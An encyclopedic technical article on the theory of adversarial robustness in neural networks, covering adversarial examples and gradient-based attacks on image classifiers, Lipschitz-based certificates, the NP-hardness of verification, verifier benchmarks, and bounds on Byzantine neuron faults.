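# The theoretical limits of training neural networks to withstand adversarial inputs and Byzantine faults

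## Networks, adversaries and what a robustness guarantee says

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving correct answers while someone tries to make it fail. The best-known attacks alter the input. For example, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier gives it the wrong label. A related problem from distributed computing is the Byzantine fault, in which a component may send any value, including the most harmful one. The component can be a single neuron in a neural network or one of the computers that train it.

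Attacks on learning systems are older than current neural networks. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, trace the first attacks to spam filtering and malware classification. Most of the theory came after 2013, when researchers found that image classifiers with excellent test results fail on altered inputs that look unchanged. Theorists have since asked how far an adversary with stated powers can move a network's output, and what training can guarantee against such an adversary.

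### The network and its training

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, for example the brightness values of an image. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function $\varphi$, the activation function. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs. If $a_j^{(l)}$ is the output of neuron $j$ in layer $l$, then

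$$a_j^{(l)}=\varphi\Big(b_j^{(l)}+\sum_i w_{ji}^{(l)}a_i^{(l-1)}\Big),\qquad a^{(0)}=x.$$

A common choice of $\varphi$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the answer $f(x)$ is the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. The network has $p$ parameters, counting both weights and biases.

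Training starts from $n$ examples, each an input $x$ with its correct label $y$, drawn from some distribution $D$. A loss function assigns a large number to a wrong or hesitant answer and a small number to a confident correct one. Gradient descent computes how the average loss would change with each of the $p$ parameters, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Each step usually uses a small random batch of examples. The same calculus gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so an attacker who knows the network can hold the parameters fixed and change $x$ in the direction that raises the loss.

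### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example for an input $x$ with label $y$ is a changed input $x+\delta$ that the network $f$ gets wrong, so $f(x+\delta)\ne y$, where the change satisfies $\|\delta\|\le r$ for a given perturbation radius $r$. The norm $\|\cdot\|$ measures the size of the change. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any one coordinate. The norm, the radius and the adversary's knowledge make up the threat model.

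The choice of norm determines which perturbations a guarantee covers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has $d=3{,}072$ numbers per image. Researchers usually test robustness on it with either an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, so that each colour value may move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. A guarantee for one of these threat models does not imply a guarantee for the other. An adversary who uses the whole ℓ∞ allowance in every coordinate makes a change of Euclidean length 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 limit. Under the ℓ2 limit, an adversary can move a single coordinate by half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

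The definition also assumes that the correct label stays the same everywhere within the radius. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, avoid this assumption by comparing the network's answer with the true label of the changed input. The two definitions hardly differ for small radii on photographs. According to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), the case that interests most researchers is one where the original and changed pictures look identical to the human eye.

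Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest ℓ2 change to an image that makes a network assign a chosen wrong label, with every pixel kept in its legal range. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they used a standard optimiser to approximate the solution, and they found adversarial examples for every sample and every network they studied. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, two of their networks had test errors below 2%. Changes of about 0.06 per pixel (a root-mean-square average, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced such networks to zero accuracy. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

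Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made against one network can fool another, so an adversary may not need to know the network it is attacking. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They then took adversarial examples made against one network and enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel. These fooled a differently shaped network trained on the same half 98% of the time, and a network trained on the other half 43% of the time. Random noise of that size caused errors less than 3% of the time. With the original, smaller changes, the examples fooled the network from the other half only 5.9% of the time, so transfer depends a good deal on the size of the changes.

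### A linear score, worked by hand

Why should a tiny change have a large effect? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs no deep network. Take a score $w\cdot x=\sum_i w_i x_i$ and a rule that answers "yes" when the score is positive. If no coordinate changes by more than $r$, then

$$|w\cdot\delta|\le\sum_i|w_i||\delta_i|\le r\sum_i|w_i|=r\|w\|_1,$$

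and the adversary reaches this bound exactly by moving each coordinate by $r$ in the direction of its weight's sign. With 1,000 weights of size 0.01, the sum of the absolute weights is 10. A change of 0.1 per coordinate therefore moves the score by 1, although each coordinate contributes only 0.001. Random changes of the same size, with signs picked by coin toss, mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.03.

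A shift of 1 can change the class of an input with a score of 0.8, but not of one with a score of 1.5. Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't alter this, since the score and the shift both grow tenfold. Robustness depends on the input's distance to the decision boundary, which is $|w\cdot x|/\|w\|_1$ in the ℓ∞ norm and $|w\cdot x|/\|w\|_2$ in the ℓ2 norm. An input with a score of 0.8 is thus 0.08 from the boundary in ℓ∞ and about 2.5 from it in ℓ2. Higher dimension helps the adversary here. A vector of 4,000 weights of size 0.005 has the same Euclidean length as the 1,000 weights above, but the same change per coordinate now moves the score by 2.

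Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten threes from sevens with 1.6% error. At $r=0.25$ its error rose to 99%. People can still read the digits after such a change, because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank. For deep networks, Goodfellow's team replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss and moved each coordinate by $r$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. This single-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method. At the same radius, it made a deeper MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

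From this they concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Later measurements count against that explanation in its literal form. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so if the explanation held, an input and its fast-gradient counterpart should lie on the same linear piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the network is more nonlinear along the attack direction than along a random one. The success of the fast-gradient method shows only that the gradient is a good guide to harmful directions. The argument that many small contributions add up holds either way.

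### Four places to attack

An adversary can attack a trained network by changing its inputs, or act earlier by corrupting some of the training data before or during learning, which is called poisoning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a defence against one need not help against the other. A network may be stable around every test image and still have a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger pattern that the poisoner planted in the training data.

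The third place is inside the network. *When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) treats each neuron as a separate device that can either crash, so that other neurons read its output as zero, or turn Byzantine and output arbitrary values. In its definition, a network tolerates a given number of faults if the output stays within a fixed error of the target function for every input and every choice of that many faulty neurons. This is stricter than most guarantees about altered inputs, which allow failure on a small share of the data. The paper also caps the values neurons can transmit, because without a cap a single Byzantine neuron could shift the output by any amount, making the guarantee unattainable.

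The fourth adversary controls machines that take part in training. Large training runs spread the work over many computers. Each computes a gradient on its share of the examples, and a server combines the gradients using an aggregation rule, the simplest of which is averaging. A Byzantine machine can send any vector in place of its gradient, and a different one at every step. An adversary who controls such machines is at least as powerful as a poisoner who controls the same share of the data, because the machines could compute correct gradients on poisoned examples and send those.

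### Robust error and three kinds of accuracy

For changes to the input, the basic quantity is the robust error, the probability that some allowed change to a random input makes the classifier wrong:

$$R_r(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,f(x+\delta)\neq y\ \text{ for some }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|\le r\,\big].$$

The adversary chooses $\delta$ after seeing $x$, so $R_r(f)$ takes the worst case around each input and averages over inputs. At $r=0$ it equals the ordinary error, and it never decreases as $r$ grows. Robust accuracy is $1-R_r(f)$.

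Nobody can usually compute this number for a large network, since that would mean checking infinitely many changes around each test input. Researchers approach it from two sides. They can run attacks and count the inputs that survive, which gives the measured robust accuracy. A better attack may still succeed where the first one failed, so the figure is an upper estimate. Or they can prove, input by input, that no allowed change alters a correct answer. The share of test inputs with such a proof is the certified accuracy. It is a lower estimate, because a proof method can fail on an input that is in fact safe. (Some methods replace the proof by a statistical guarantee with a small stated chance of error.) On a given test set and threat model,

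$$\text{certified}\ \le\ \text{true robust}\ \le\ \text{measured robust}\ \le\ \text{ordinary accuracy}.$$

For the linear score the first three coincide, because the worst change is known exactly.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists a small five-layer network with 44.73% ordinary accuracy, 32.64% measured robust accuracy and 32.24% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Its true robust accuracy lies between the last two figures, which are only 0.4 points apart, but the network is a poor classifier. On the same list, an ordinarily trained network reaches 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack, while the top entry reaches 93.68% and 73.71%, though its accuracy under attack is measured, not proven.

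A network's measured robustness can fall when evaluators add or adapt attacks. The leaderboard's standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. One network scored 71.28% on it but dropped to 64.20% when evaluators added adversarial images made against the network it was built from. Another dropped from 75.28% to 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design, and lost first place.

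Ordinary accuracy should be reported alongside the other two because a robust network can be less accurate on unaltered data. The top entry seems to lose only about one point, but it was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's robust models with ordinary ones more systematically. For the 90 of 186 models with a published ordinary figure for exactly the same architecture, the average loss ranged from 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 limit to 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. The ordinary networks did not always share the robust ones' training recipe, so the losses do not measure the effect of robust training alone.

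### Five kinds of limit

High robust error can have several different causes. Bubeck and colleagues listed four: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Degwekar and colleagues discuss another case, in which a robust classifier exists but takes too long to run. If we replace running time with network size in that case, there are five kinds of limit.

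1. No robust classifier exists. Bubeck and colleagues discuss a result of this kind by Fawzi and colleagues, for images that a smooth map generates from a list of random Gaussian numbers. No classifier withstands a modest change to those numbers. The result loses its force if the map has a large Lipschitz constant (the largest ratio of output change to input change), because a modest change to the numbers may then alter the image visibly. Bubeck and colleagues suspect that this holds for real images, since people seem to classify them robustly with few errors.

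2. A robust classifier exists, but only a very large network can compute it. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any function, robust ones included, which leaves open how many neurons are enough. Degwekar and colleagues constructed tasks where a fast ordinary classifier exists and a robust one exists, but no fast robust one does. Their theorem concerns running time. Size is a close relative, since the time to evaluate a network grows with its number of parameters.

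3. A network of reasonable size would do, but learning it takes too many examples. In a task due to Schmidt and colleagues, with two well-separated Gaussian clouds as the classes, one example is enough for ordinary learning. Robust learning against ℓ∞ changes of constant size needs a number that grows at least like $\sqrt d$.

4. The examples suffice, but extracting the classifier from them takes too much computation. Bubeck and colleagues constructed such a task for algorithms that learn through statistical averages over the data, a class that includes gradient descent.

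5. A practical method exists, but the usual algorithm ends up somewhere else. Ordinary training contains no instruction to resist attack, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out. Adversarial training, which fits the network to inputs altered to raise its loss, is the main attempt to supply one.

The constructions show that the second, third and fourth limits can each occur on tasks built for the purpose, but not that any of them occurs on photographs. The leaderboard cannot settle this either, because the twenty-point gap between 93.68% and 73.71% on CIFAR-10 is consistent with more than one of the five limits.

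## How far the output moves when the input changes

For a linear score, the weights alone determine how far an adversary can move the output: a change of Euclidean length $r$ shifts $w\cdot x$ by at most $r\|w\|_2$. A deep network has no single weight vector, so theorists use its Lipschitz constant instead. Write $F(x)$ for the list of class scores, as opposed to $f(x)$, the winning class. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number $L$ with

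$$\|F(x)-F(x')\|_2\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2\quad\text{for all inputs }x,x'.$$

For the linear score, $L=\|w\|_2$. Norms in this section are ℓ2 unless the text names another.

Because the condition covers every pair of inputs, $L$ is a global constant. For a local Lipschitz constant, the condition must hold only for pairs inside some region, such as the ball of radius $r$ around one image. The local constant is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller. The function ReLU$(10x)$ has a global constant of 10, but its local constant on any interval of negative numbers is 0.

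The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a differentiable function with a single output is the length of its longest gradient (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it has one gradient on each piece of the input space, and finding $L$ exactly means finding the steepest piece.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

Suppose class $a$ has the highest score at $x$, with margin $m$. Another class $b$ can overtake it only if the difference $F_a-F_b$ falls by at least $m$. Let $\Delta=F(x+\delta)-F(x)$ be the movement of the scores. Then

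$$|\Delta_a-\Delta_b|\le\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|_2\le\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

so the prediction cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version. For the ℓ∞ norm, with $L$ also measured in that norm, the radius is $m/(2L)$. The factor $\sqrt2$ in the ℓ2 radius cannot be improved in general. For example, a network that outputs its two inputs unchanged as its two scores has $L=1$, and each pair of inputs lies exactly $m/\sqrt2$ from the line where the scores are equal.

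The margin on a CIFAR-10 image must exceed $0.71L$ to certify the image at the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, so certifying against every such change with the same constant requires a margin above $2.46L$. Once $L$ is available, computing each certificate takes a single division.

The certificate is usually pessimistic. It allows for every movement of the scores up to length $L\|\delta\|_2$, but Massena and colleagues note that not all of these movements are attainable. It also uses the largest rate of change found anywhere, which may be higher than the rate near the image $x$. A local constant corrects this second problem. If $L_r$ is the constant on the ball of radius $r$ around $x$, the prediction holds up to the smaller of $r$ and $m/(\sqrt2 L_r)$. In practice, a third problem often matters more. $L$ is usually too hard to compute for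 a large network, so a valid certificate has to use an upper bound on $L$, and a loose bound shrinks the certified radius.

### Multiplying the layers

The simplest such number comes from following a change through the network. If the first layer stretches it by at most $L_1$ and the second by at most $L_2$, the two together stretch it by at most $L_1L_2$. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $M$ has as its constant the norm $\|M\|_2$, the largest factor by which $M$ lengthens any vector. ReLU has constant 1. For a network with $K$ matrices, therefore,

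$$L\le\|M_1\|_2\,\|M_2\|_2\cdots\|M_K\|_2.$$

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trace this bound to Szegedy and colleagues' paper on adversarial examples and treat the sigmoid, an older S-shaped activation, as having a Lipschitz constant of 1. Luo and colleagues give the exact constant as 1/4, which tightens the bound for sigmoid networks by a factor of four per hidden layer.

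The function $|x|$ shows that the product of the layers' norms can overestimate the Lipschitz constant. A network with two hidden neurons computes it as ReLU$(x)$ + ReLU$(-x)$. Its first matrix is the column $(1,-1)$ and its second is the row $(1,1)$. Each has norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. But $|x|$ never changes faster than $x$ does, so the true constant is 1. The bound is too large because at most one of the two neurons is on at any input, and only that one passes the change along, while the bound allows for both neurons rising together, which is the change the second layer amplifies most.

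The error compounds with depth. Applying the same network to $|x|$ returns $|x|$ but doubles the bound. Ten copies in a row have a product bound of 1,024, although their true Lipschitz constant is 1.

Trained networks behave similarly. Scaman and Virmaux showed that the product equals $L$ only if every activation layer turns the most-stretched direction of one matrix into the most sensitive direction of the next. If each matrix had one dominant direction and these directions were random, the product would overstate $L$ by a factor of at least about $\pi$ per activation layer, or nearly 100 for a network with five matrices. They proposed a tighter bound, SeqLip, that accounts for misalignment between neighbouring layers. They tested both bounds on networks with 20 neurons per layer, trained on a synthetic function of two inputs, where a grid search gives a close estimate of the true constant.

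| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip bound | Grid-search estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

At ten layers, the product bound is more than 1,100 times the estimate, and every certified radius shrinks by the same factor. For AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, the product bound was 36 million and SeqLip gave about 5.5 million. Even a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only about one millionth. Nobody can run a grid search over AlexNet's inputs, so Scaman and Virmaux left open how much this number overstates the true value.

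Tighter bounds exist for smaller networks. The convex-programming method of *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives values very close to the true constant on networks trained for MNIST. Another option is to build each layer with a small constant, which keeps the product of the constants small.

### Why the exact answer is hard to compute

If a network has one hidden layer of $n$ ReLU neurons and its output is the sum of their values, its gradient at any input is the sum of the weight vectors of the active neurons. When all $n$ weight vectors are linearly independent, every combination of active and inactive neurons occurs at some input, so computing the Lipschitz constant $L$ means finding which of the $2^n$ subsets of these vectors has the longest sum. Scaman and Virmaux used networks of this kind to prove that computing $L$ exactly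 is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. A polynomial-time algorithm for computing $L$ would therefore make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

Verification is the narrower problem of deciding whether any input in a given region produces a forbidden output. For robustness, the region contains every allowed modification of one image, and the forbidden outputs are those in which another class scores highest. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear constraints on inputs and outputs. This means that the problem is NP-hard, but that anyone who has a violating input can easily confirm it by running the network. No similarly short check is known for showing that no violating input exists.

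Their proof encodes a logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each requiring at least one of three true-or-false entries to be true, and the problem is to satisfy all clauses at once. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and let $1-x$ be the negation of $x$. For a clause with entries $q_1,q_2,q_3$, the network computes

$$y=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3),$$

which is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the sum of these values over all $c$ clauses. It can reach $c$ exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, so a verifier that could always settle the question quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

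The proof also has to exclude inputs between 0 and 1. The constraint that Katz and colleagues give for this purpose fails, because it requires ReLU$(\varepsilon-x)$ + ReLU$(x-1+\varepsilon)$ to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$, and every $x$ from 0 to 1 meets that condition. The theorem still holds, because the proof can instead require $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)=0$. On this interval, the expression equals the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$, so it is zero only at 0 and 1.

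According to *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (2020), it is hard even to approximate the constant in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms to within a factor that grows almost linearly with the input dimension. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), Froese, Grillo and colleagues ask whether the problem is easier when the network has few inputs. They start from the problem of finding a clique, a set of nodes in a graph that are all joined to one another. From any graph whose nodes have $k$ colours, they build a network with $k$ inputs and one hidden layer. Its largest output is $k+k(k-1)/2$ if the graph has a clique with one node of each colour, and at least 1 less if it has none.

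For these networks, it is also NP-hard to approximate the size of the smallest adversarial change to within any fixed factor. If a classifier labels an input "yes" when the output exceeds a threshold halfway between the two cases, then some finite change turns a "no" into a "yes" exactly when such a clique exists. An algorithm that approximated the size of the smallest such change would therefore have to determine whether the clique exists.

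The obvious exact method lists all linear pieces and solves a linear programme on each. With $h$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs, this takes time of order $n^{hd}$, times a polynomial in the size of the problem. Froese and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the exponent must grow in proportion to $d$ for any algorithm, assuming that 3-SAT needs exponential time. Depth is a separate obstacle, because deciding whether a deep network ever gives a positive output is NP-hard even when the network has a single input. Some restricted classes are easier. For example, the ℓ1 Lipschitz constant can be computed in polynomial time if the network's construction guarantees a convex function.

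### Verifying particular networks

These theorems rule out an algorithm that is fast on every network, but a given trained network may still be easy to verify. A complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample if given enough time. Most current ones use branch and bound. The verifier first bounds the input to each neuron over the allowed region. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout the region is linear there and needs no approximation. The verifier encloses each remaining ReLU between two straight lines and checks whether these looser constraints are enough to prove the property. If not, it picks one of the remaining neurons, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and repeats the procedure in each. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every split, but good bounds settle most of them early.

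Katz and colleagues tested an early complete verifier on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each network has 5 inputs and 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. With 50 neurons per layer, the count $n^{hd}$ is about $10^{51}$. For one safety property, the verifier produced proofs for 41 networks, using a total of about 1.5 million case splits, and ran out of time on the other four. The deepest chain of splits averaged 47 of the 300 neurons. The verifier took about 110 hours in total.

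Verification time depends heavily on the radius, because a larger region leaves more neurons undecided. Around one test point, the same verifier proved robustness to ℓ∞ changes of 0.01 in 6 seconds, but needed four hours for changes of 0.1. Around another, it found a counterexample at 0.05 and a proof at 0.025, so the smallest adversarial change lies between those two values.

Current verifiers handle much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest, an image classifier called VGG-16, accounted for only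 18 instances, so the overall success rate is weak evidence about networks of that size. The evidence is firmer for image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, which made up 400 instances. α,β-CROWN solved at least 191 of these, since it left only 209 instances unsolved in the whole track.

The 94% is not a success rate for networks in general, because the proposers of each benchmark chose its difficulty. For the classifiers just mentioned, they made the task harder by removing images that a basic bounding method could already verify. For vision transformers, a newer type of image network, they made it easier by using shallow models with at most 76,000 parameters and an ℓ∞ radius of only 1/255.

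The guarantee also depends on the verifier's code being correct. Eight of the 13 tools gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. To catch such errors, the organisers included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with known answers. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds at every step, so the verdict on an input very close to the decision boundary can depend on the software that runs the network.

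A verifier can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six such convolutional image classifiers, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.04% and a wider version had 60.28%, but the verifier timed out on 6.58% of images for the standard network and 14.33% for the wider one. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one, so the wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

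## How far the output moves when neurons fail or send arbitrary values

A fault inside a network can move the output even when the input is correct. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui treat the network as a distributed system of separate neurons. This model fits neuromorphic chips, on which each neuron is a physical circuit that can break on its own. They ask how many neurons can fail before the output becomes unacceptable, assuming that nobody can retrain the network afterward.

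How far faults can acceptably move the output depends on how much more accurate the network is than its users need. Let $T(x)$ be the value the network should compute and $F(x)$ its actual output, here a single number. Suppose the fault-free network is always within $\varepsilon'$ of $T(x)$, and its users can accept an error of up to $\varepsilon$. Faults can then move the output by up to $\varepsilon-\varepsilon'$ without exceeding the acceptable error. A network with the fewest neurons that can achieve error $\varepsilon$ cannot lose any of them, but most trained networks are larger than this minimum.

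### One uncapped neuron defeats any network

Take a neuron in the last hidden layer whose outgoing weight $w$ is not zero, and let it send any number it likes. If it sends its correct value plus $\lambda$, the output moves by $w\lambda$. The fault-free output was within $\varepsilon'$ of the target, so the new error is at least $|w||\lambda|-\varepsilon'$. This exceeds $\varepsilon$ as soon as

$$|\lambda|>\frac{\varepsilon+\varepsilon'}{|w|}.$$

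Adding neurons or shrinking the weights doesn't limit the damage from a faulty neuron in the last layer, because the neuron can send a larger number to compensate. In earlier layers, a bounded activation function such as the sigmoid limits the damage by keeping the next layer's outputs between 0 and 1, whatever inputs it receives. A guarantee that covers every choice of faulty neuron must include the last layer, so El Mhamdi and Guerraoui capped the values that neurons can transmit. They justified the cap on the grounds that a physical connection can carry only a limited charge.

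### Crashes in a single layer

Crashes need no separate cap when the activation is a sigmoid. A crashed neuron counts as sending 0, and its correct value was at most 1. With one hidden layer, the crash of neuron $i$ therefore removes at most $|w_i|$ from the output. If $W$ is the largest absolute output weight, $f$ crashes move the output by at most $fW$, and the network tolerates them whenever

$$f\le\frac{\varepsilon-\varepsilon'}{W}.$$

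With $W=0.01$ and 0.15 of accuracy to spare, the network can tolerate the crash of any 15 neurons. The total number of neurons does not appear in the formula, so extra neurons help only if they let the network spread its output over smaller weights.

### Errors that pass through several layers

With more layers, correct neurons pass on the errors they receive. Let the network have $h$ hidden layers, with $N_l$ neurons in layer $l$, of which $f_l$ are faulty. Let $W_l$ be the largest absolute weight into layer $l$, and $W_{h+1}$ the largest into the output. $K$ now stands for the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1/4 for the standard sigmoid. Let $C$ be the most a faulty neuron's value can differ from its value in the fault-free network.

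Write $S_l$ for the sum of the absolute deviations of all neurons in layer $l$. The faulty neurons contribute at most $f_lC$. Each correct neuron receives a sum that is off by at most $W_lS_{l-1}$, and its activation function turns this into an output error of at most $KW_lS_{l-1}$. Hence

$$S_l\le f_lC+K(N_l-f_l)W_lS_{l-1},\qquad S_0=0.$$

The output moves by at most $W_{h+1}S_h$. Substituting each layer's inequality into the next gives the bound that El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call the forward error propagation:

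$$|F_{\text{faulty}}(x)-F(x)|\le C\,W_{h+1}\sum_{l=1}^{h}f_l\prod_{l'=l+1}^{h}K(N_{l'}-f_{l'})W_{l'}.$$

Each term of the sum bounds the effect of one layer's faults on the output. The $f_l$ faulty neurons in layer $l$ each introduce an error of up to $C$. Every later layer multiplies the total by its largest weight, the slope, and the number of correct neurons that pass the error on. Faulty neurons in those later layers are not counted because their own terms already allow for the full deviation $C$. As in the product bound for changed inputs, the factors multiply from layer to layer, so the bound can grow exponentially with depth.

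An example network has two hidden layers, with $K=0.25$, $C=1$, ten neurons in layer 2, and largest weights of 0.5 into layer 2 and 0.1 into the output. One fault in layer 1 changes each sum in layer 2 by at most 0.5 and each output of that layer by at most 0.125. Ten such changes, each multiplied by a weight of at most 0.1, move the final output by at most 0.125. One fault in layer 2 moves it by at most 0.1. If both faults happen together, only nine correct neurons in layer 2 pass on the error from layer 1, and the bound is $0.1125+0.1=0.2125$. If the final output can move by 0.15 and still be accurate enough, the network tolerates either fault alone, but the bound does not guarantee that it tolerates both.

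The same method covers milder errors. A faulty connection that changes a neuron's incoming sum by $\lambda$ changes that neuron's output by at most $K\lambda$, so it counts as a small fault in the neuron. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also applied the method to low-precision hardware, where rounding makes every neuron's output slightly wrong.

### Copying neurons

One way to use extra neurons is to replace every neuron with ten identical copies and divide all their outgoing weights by ten. Each neuron in the next layer then receives ten equal signals at a tenth of the weight, so its sum is unchanged and the network computes the same function. In the example, the bound falls by a factor of ten:

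| | Original | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in layer 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Largest weight into layer 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Largest weight into the output | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Bound for one fault in layer 1 | 0.125 | 0.0125 |
| Bound for one fault in layer 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

With enough copies, a network can tolerate any fixed number of capped faults, provided that it is more accurate than required. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui stated a similar result, but their proof requires only that the layers be large enough. The weights must also shrink, because widening the layers alone lets more neurons pass on each error, which makes the bound worse.

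Copying gives no protection against a fixed proportion of faults. If ten of the copied neurons in layer 1 fail instead of one, the bound returns to 0.125. Having ten times as many neurons in both layers also requires a hundred times as many connections between them.

### Correcting the cap

The published proof contains a slip that affects the meaning of $C$. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui assume that a Byzantine neuron sends a value of at most $C$ in absolute size. In the one-layer step, they multiply the outgoing weight by the value sent, but the output moves by the weight times the deviation from the correct value. Suppose $C=1$, the correct value is close to 1 and the faulty neuron sends $-1$. The deviation is almost 2, so with an output weight of 0.1 the output moves by almost 0.2, which is almost twice the published bound of 0.1.

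The version above avoids the problem because $C$ limits the deviation from the correct value. If the hardware limits only the value sent, and correct values lie between 0 and 1, the formula holds with $C+1$ in place of $C$. If receiving neurons accept only values from 0 to 1, no deviation can exceed 1, and the worked example is correct.

### In what sense the bound is tight

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui describe their bounds as tight, meaning that the worst cases of all the steps in the derivation can occur together in some network, so no smaller formula in the same quantities would hold for every network. The one-layer crash bound is reached only when the failing neurons all have the largest weight, with matching signs, and all send values near 1 on an input where the network's ordinary error is also at its worst. A particular trained network may have no such input, in which case it tolerates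 more crashes than the formula guarantees.

With several layers, the output can reach the bound only if the activation function is also at its steepest. The worked example comes close, because a standard sigmoid changes by 0.1244 when its input moves from $-0.25$ to $0.25$. A fault in layer 1 can therefore move the output by 0.1244, against a bound of 0.125. With weights of 5 instead of 0.5 into layer 2, the bound on each neuron's change there would be 1.25, more than the sigmoid's whole range.

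A correctly working ReLU neuron can output any non-negative number, so the activation function does not cap its output. For crashes, it is enough to know the largest value that each layer produces on the permitted inputs. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) uses such a network-specific cap and suggests computing it as the diameter of the input space times the activation's Lipschitz constant. This formula leaves out the weights. For example, a ReLU neuron with a weight of 10 on an input between 0 and 1 can output 10. For Byzantine faults, the receiving side has to clip the values it receives, because a faulty neuron cannot be relied on to clip its own output.

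### Random crashes

A worst-case guarantee can be too strict for parts that fail at random, and testing every case is rarely possible. A chip with 150 neurons that may lose 50 of them has about $2\times10^{40}$ possible sets of failures. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore bounded the average error over all sets of $f$ crashes and all inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, every neuron is equally likely to be in the failing set, so the mean absolute weight $W_{\text{mean}}$ can replace the largest absolute weight in the bound. The average shift is then at most $fCW_{\text{mean}}$.

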